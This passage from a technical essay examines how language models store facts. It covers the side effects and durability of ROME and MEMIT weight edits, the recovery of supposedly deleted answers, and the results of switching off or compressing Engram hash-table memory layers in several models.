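| Other facts about the subject | The subject's mother stays the same | 37.6% |

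The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea that the edits are precise. The model got these facts right before the edit, which should have left them unchanged. ROME's key does not distinguish between relations, so it is unsurprising that editing one disturbs others. Results were much better for alternative names for the subject, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting.

In a sample of 200 cases where a ROME edit to Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA failed to carry over to related facts, the model gave its original answer in only 20.5%, avoided answering in 45%, and wrote something wrong or unrelated in the rest. Stating the new fact in the prompt, with the words "Imagine that", worked much better than editing the weights, and beat ROME by 29 percentage points on LLaMA. The model could evidently reason from the new fact when it was in the prompt, so the problem was how the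 edit had stored it.

Questions that combine several facts show the same gap. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, changed up to four facts in a chain and asked questions that depended on the whole chain, such as who is married to the British prime minister after a change of prime minister. GPT-J answered 40.5% of these combined questions before editing. After editing with ROME, it could state all the individual facts in 84.6% of the chains but answered only 7.4% of the combined questions. Asking the edited model to reason step by step raised its score to 19.9%, perhaps because it then writes out the subject's name, which supplies the key.

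Some unwanted changes follow similarity rather than logic. In the LessWrong tests, editing where cheese comes from had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese, but changed the answers for some individual cheeses. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that such side effects come mainly from correlations between a model's internal representations, which is also what we would expect if keys overlap. A geometric memory would be even harder to edit without side effects, because moving one term's vector changes its relation to every other term.

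### Damage from repeated edits

Each ROME edit slightly disturbs the outputs for other keys, and these disturbances accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT was used to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, the model got steadily worse at recalling neighbouring facts. It also lost some of the earlier edits, though only about a third as many as with ROME.

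The formulas suggest a reason. C describes the keys that the layer receives from ordinary text. The methods calculate it once, in advance, so it gives no special protection to facts added by earlier edits. When MEMIT makes all its edits at once, K contains all the new keys, and the calculation balances them against one another. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT did best when it made 1,000 edits in a single batch and much worse when it made them in small batches.

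Some single edits with ROME made a model collapse immediately. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli traced these collapses to irregularities in the program, which they corrected, so the collapses are little evidence of how models store facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) confirms on one such edit that the correction returns all measures to their normal range.

The corrected program still failed over many successive edits. After Yang and colleagues used it to make 1,000 edits in sequence, all three models gave the intended answer to only 0.1% of the edited questions by their strict test. Simple fine-tuning of one layer averaged 40.5%, but it badly damaged unrelated answers. *ALOE* (2026) likewise reports that ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their effect on two Llama models during long series of edits.

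General benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) found that ROME lowered Llama 3's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU more than any other method did, but by only 1.17%. Most questions on such a test are unrelated to the edited subjects, so a good score is weak evidence that an edit changed nothing else.

### Deleted or suppressed

A model that no longer says "Paris" may have lost the association, or may still store it in weights that no longer determine the answer. Distinguishing these cases requires trying to recover the old answer without supplying it; asking the original question again is not enough.

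Holmov and colleagues made such an attempt on edited models. They trained a mask that sets a small share of the weights in an edited matrix to zero, using 3,000 edits to different facts. The same mask had to work for all of them, so it could not simply memorise each old answer. They then applied it to edits it had not been trained on:

| Method and model | Weights removed from the edited matrix | Old answer ahead again | Same top answer as before the edit |
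|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Before masking, almost none of the ROME edits left the old answer more probable than the new one. Applying the mask while ROME made new edits cut its success rate from 98% to 38%. Edits to unrelated facts therefore depend on many of the same positions in the matrix.

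Removing weights cannot add information about a particular landmark's city, so the old answers must have survived somewhere. The experiment does not show whether they survived in other layers, in attention weights or in the untouched part of the edited matrix. The test facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts, so the mask may have learned to favour common answers for those relations. This could explain some of the recoveries, but is unlikely to explain why the model returned to its exact original answer in 60 to 78% of cases.

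A procedure designed to delete an answer, rather than replace it as ROME and MEMIT do, might do better but would face the same difficulty. Models often have alternative paths to an attribute, and a reverse question uses a different entry. Even if a procedure removed every direct association between the tower and Paris, the model could still work out the city from the fact that the tower stands beside the Seine. Deleting a fact therefore means disabling every route to it, and a tester can try only a limited number of them. Recovering the answer proves that the information remained, but a tester who can't recover it might just have used the wrong prompt or mask.

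### What a successful edit proves

ROME's formula works even if the matrix it changes contains nothing about the subject. In that case Wk* is zero, and the formula reduces to adding v* k*ᵀ / (k* · k*), so the edited matrix still returns v* whenever the key appears. In the small memory, the row for Rome contained only zeros before the edit, yet the edit stored the tower's new location there. A successful edit thus proves that the chosen weights can hold a new association and that the rest of the model will act on it, but not that those weights held the old association.

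Edited facts may also not be representative of the facts a model learns in training. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that models retain edited facts less well through later fine-tuning than facts from their original training. It suggests that an edit concentrates a fact in the changed layer, while ordinary training, which presents the fact in many different wordings, probably spreads it over several layers.

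The side effects of an edit are more informative than its success rate. If editing one layer to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also placed it in Italy, removed it from descriptions of Paris and left its height unchanged, that would be much stronger evidence that the layer held something like a link in a semantic network. Neither ROME nor MEMIT has come close to this, but their failure does not rule out such a place, because both methods also introduce an unusually strong signal that disturbs later layers.

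## Models with a separate memory table

Tracing and editing start from a trained model in which no weights were reserved for facts. Researchers can also build a model with a separate table for stored associations, train the table together with the rest of the model, and then switch the table off to see what the model can no longer do.

Product-key memory, a trainable memory layer from 2019, put a very large set of key-value pairs into a transformer and fetched only the values whose keys best matched the model's current vector. PEER (2024), Memory+ and UltraMem (both 2025) developed the idea further. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) presented Engram, a design in which only the last few tokens of the text determine which rows of the memory table the model fetches. The researchers, from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, call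 this conditional memory.

One argument for a separate memory table is that an ordinary transformer wastes its early layers on assembling familiar names. In one example, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represents "Wales" as a country, then as part of a title, and only in the sixth layer as Diana. A table could supply much of this information in one step, because the same few tokens usually refer to the same person.

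### Looking up "Alexander the Great"

Suppose a model with an Engram table has just read "Alexander the Great". At the token "Great", the lookup works like this:

1. A fixed mapping gives variants of a token, such as "Great" and "great", the same number. This makes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens 23% smaller.
2. The last two tokens ("the great") and the last three ("alexander the great") each form a key.
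3. Eight hash functions turn each key into eight row numbers. A hash function scrambles the token numbers by fixed arithmetic, so the same key always leads to the same row, but similar keys lead to unrelated rows.
4. The model reads one row for each of these sixteen row numbers, each from a different table, and joins the rows into one long vector e.
5. It compares e with the residual-stream vector h to compute a gate α, a number between 0 and 1.
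6. It adds the retrieved information to the residual stream, multiplied by the gate.

In symbols, the last two steps are

k = W_K e and v = W_V e

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √*d*)

h ← h + α v

Here norm rescales a vector to a standard length, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so that 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. The original design also mixes the results of neighbouring positions, but leaving this out made little difference.

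No table could have a row for every possible sequence of tokens, so unrelated phrases have to share rows. The eight hash functions limit the damage, because two phrases that share a row in one table almost certainly have different rows in the other seven. The gate can also limit the damage by reducing the contribution of the vector e to almost nothing when e doesn't fit the context. This works because h already contains information from earlier words, while e is the same whatever the text is about.

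In Engram-27B, a test model with 26.7 billion parameters, the gates were large at the end of "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way", so the table evidently stores stock phrases as well as names. The model computes eight gates for each token, and Cheng and colleagues displayed only the gates that showed this pattern most clearly.

The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows in advance from ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on AI chips. In one test, a table with 100 billion parameters slowed a model by at most 2.8%.

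### Dividing the parameters

Cheng and colleagues tested how many of a mixture-of-experts model's spare parameters (those that a given token does not use) should go to a memory table. They removed some of the experts and gave their parameters to the table, keeping the model's total size and the amount of computation per token the same. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, the error on unseen text fell from 1.7248 without a table to 1.7109 when the table had about 20% of the spare parameters. The best share was 20 to 25% at both model sizes they tested. With about 60% in the table, the model did roughly as well as with no table.

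They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens each:

| Test (score in %) | No table, 26.7 billion parameters | 5.7 billion in the table, 26.7 billion in total | 18.5 billion in the table, 39.5 billion in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about often obscure entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
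| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

At equal size, the table hardly improved recall of obscure facts, as we would expect if total size determines how many facts a model can hold. Reasoning improved much more. The researchers think this is because the table relieves the early layers of assembling names and phrases, which leaves more layers for other work. They found that the vectors in layer 5 of Engram-27B most resembled those in about layer 12 of the model without a table. This similarity fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

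Alibaba's Qwen team repeated the allocation experiment in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) and got a less favourable result. The error was also lowest with 25% of the parameters in the table, at 1.197 compared with 1.202 without a table. But the benchmark scores did not clearly improve, and MMLU fell slightly, from 68.25 to 67.71.

The Qwen team therefore tested tables that added parameters instead of replacing experts. The error kept falling as the table grew, from 1.585 without a table to 1.526 with the largest. Most benchmark scores stopped improving much earlier, though scores on Chinese exam questions continued to rise. The team also found that changing which layer received the table's output made little difference, whereas Cheng and colleagues had found the second layer best and deeper layers worse.

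### Switching the table off

To test what the table had stored during training, Cheng and colleagues set its output to zero in Engram-27B and left everything else unchanged. The model kept 29 to 44% of its original score on factual benchmarks and 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the supplied text contains the answer. They conclude that the table is "the primary repository for parametric knowledge", meaning knowledge stored in the weights.

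Without its table, the model kept 29% of its TriviaQA score, about 15 points out of 50.7. The comparison model, which never had a table, scored 48.8. Ordinary weights can therefore support nearly the same recall, and the model learned to rely on the table only because it had one. The experiment doesn't show where a model without a table keeps its facts.

The researchers caution that the model was never trained to run without its table. Later layers were trained with the table's output, so removing it can disrupt them as well as take away stored information. The researchers emphasise the factual and reading benchmarks because these gave the clearest results. The good reading scores show that removing the table did not disrupt the model generally, but it could still have disrupted how the model handles names. If the table helps the model work out whom a name refers to, switching it off could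 block access to facts stored in other weights.

Two released models allow the same test at a much larger scale. DeepSeek's report on its September 2026 model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives the model 552 billion parameters in its main network, or backbone, and another 196 billion in Engram tables. The tables feed into the second and fifteenth of its 40 layers. In each of these layers, the model looks up the last two, three and four tokens with eight hash functions each, in tables of about 16 million rows with 256 numbers per row:

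2 layers × 3 lengths × 8 hash functions × 16 million rows × 256 numbers ≈ 197 billion

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which the Qwen team described in August 2026, has 125 billion parameters, plus another 51 billion in tables that feed into its second layer. The model looks up only the last two tokens and the last three tokens in these tables.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, set all the table rows of both models to zero:

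| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with tables | Without | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with tables | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4% | 15.6% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| NQ-open (questions people typed into a search engine) | 32.7% | 23.4% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| TriviaQA | 82.8% | 68.4% | 75.4% | 65.7% |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 89.5% | 81.4% | 88.8% | 84.3% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 36.8 points on PopQA, or 70% of its score. Its answers remained well formed but stated the wrong facts. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next lost a third of its score on the same questions. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's table is much smaller and feeds into only one layer, and the model was trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

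On TriviaQA, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept 83% of its score, while Engram-27B kept only 29%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a far larger backbone and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, about 170 times as many as Engram-27B. Its backbone probably stores most of the well-known facts and depends on the tables mainly for obscure ones. The knowledge that training puts in a table therefore depends on the rest of the model.

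Judging by DeepSeek's own results, parameters in a table seem to add to factual recall roughly as other parameters do. DeepSeek compared three models on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions. The older V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 30.1%, and V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, scored 55.2%. If scores between these two rise evenly with the logarithm of size, a model with 552 billion parameters should score about 40%, and one with 748 billion about 44%. V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters without its tables and 748 billion with them, scored 42.3%. This is only a rough check because the three models had different training data.

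### Why rare names get the largest gates

When asked "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash correctly answers Anthony Burgess. Chen and colleagues recorded the model's gates at each token. At "The", where the last two tokens are "of the", the gate was only 0.035. The rows for this pair came up about half a million times in a sample of 115 million tokens. The three tokens of "Pianoplayers" had gates between 0.20 and 0.26, and their rows came up at most 15 times in the sample.

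The pattern held across 4,000 PopQA questions. To estimate how much each lookup matters, the researchers combined the size of the gate with the size of the row it multiplies. These are the results for two-token keys in the second layer:

| How often the row came up in the sample | Share of lookups | Share of estimated importance |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 14% | 23% |
| More than 1,000 times | 32% | 4% |

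Training may explain the pattern. The best word to follow "of the" depends on the rest of the text, and a row for those two tokens contains nothing about the rest. "Of the" is also so common that the backbone learns to handle it well without help. "Pianoplayers", by contrast, nearly always refers to one novel, and few texts mention it. If the backbone had to store the novel's author, that fact would compete with everything else stored in the same weights. A table row changes only when its own key, or another key that shares the row, appears in the text, so later training is less likely to overwrite it. DeepSeek also trained the tables at five times the usual learning rate, which should help a row learn from few examples. Chen and colleagues measured the pattern but did not test its causes.

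Not every table shows this pattern. The researchers cite a small model, trained on only 82 million tokens, whose gates favoured common sequences, though less so as training continued. The pattern may appear only after much longer training.

The gate also varies with context. In the fifteenth layer, the square of the gate for "a good" was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

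### What a row can hold

Each table row has a definite address, like a link in a semantic network, but it doesn't correspond to a single fact. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has about 99,000 different tokens after normalisation, which can form 9.8 billion pairs. Each table has 16 million rows, so about 600 possible pairs share each row, though most pairs never occur in real text. The information about any one phrase is also spread over rows in many tables. Erasing one row would remove a small part of what the model retrieves for that phrase and slightly change what it retrieves for others.

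The address also depends on the words, not on what the question asks. The model fetches the same rows at the title for "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?" and "When did The Pianoplayers come out?", so either those rows contain several facts about the novel or later layers must find the requested fact elsewhere. For a question about which novels Anthony Burgess wrote, the model fetches the rows at his name instead. A fact stored under the title would not be available there, as in the reversal curse.

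Compressing the tables limits how much information they can contain. Chen and colleagues replaced the table's 8-bit numbers with shorter codes and tested the model on PopQA again:

| Bits per number | PopQA score |
|---|---|
| 8.25 (original) | 52.4% |
| 3.19 | 52.2% |
| 2.13 | 51.5% |
| 1.06 | 48.5% |

The tables therefore need no more than about two bits per parameter to answer nearly all the questions the original tables could. This is close to the capacity Allen-Zhu and Li measured for invented biographies, but the tables may use much less. At about one bit, the model wrongly named Ellen Gilchrist as the author of *The Pianoplayers*. It lost 6.2 points on the quarter of questions about the least-known subjects but only 1.5 on the quarter about the best-known. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also lost least on the best-known subjects, though its largest loss was in the second-least-known quarter.

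Switching off or compressing a table doesn't show whether its rows contain the author's name or only identify the novel. If they only identify the novel, the backbone would store the author's name and use the novel's identity to look it up. Removing the table would cause the same wrong answer in both cases.

Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Grafting*, show that table rows can be useful even if training never wrote facts into them. They ran an existing Qwen model on the million most frequent sequences of each length from two to four tokens and saved the model's vector at the last token of each sequence. A new model with 2.8 billion parameters used these vectors as fixed table rows and learned how to read them. It also learned an ordinary Engram table for sequences not on the list. Its average score on nine benchmarks was 53.9%, compared with 52.4% with an ordinary Engram table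 alone and 52.0% with no table. In a smaller model, the ordinary table lowered the average from 45.6% to 45.0%, while the best set of copied vectors raised it to 47.0%.

The Qwen model had produced each vector from a short phrase without seeing any question, so the rows worked as general representations of phrases. But these were common phrases, and the benchmarks mostly tested reading and common sense, so the experiment doesn't show what the rows for "Pianoplayers" contain. Copying one novel's rows into another's wouldn't show this either, for the same reason that activation patching doesn't locate storage. A better test would be to read the author's name directly from the retrieved vector.
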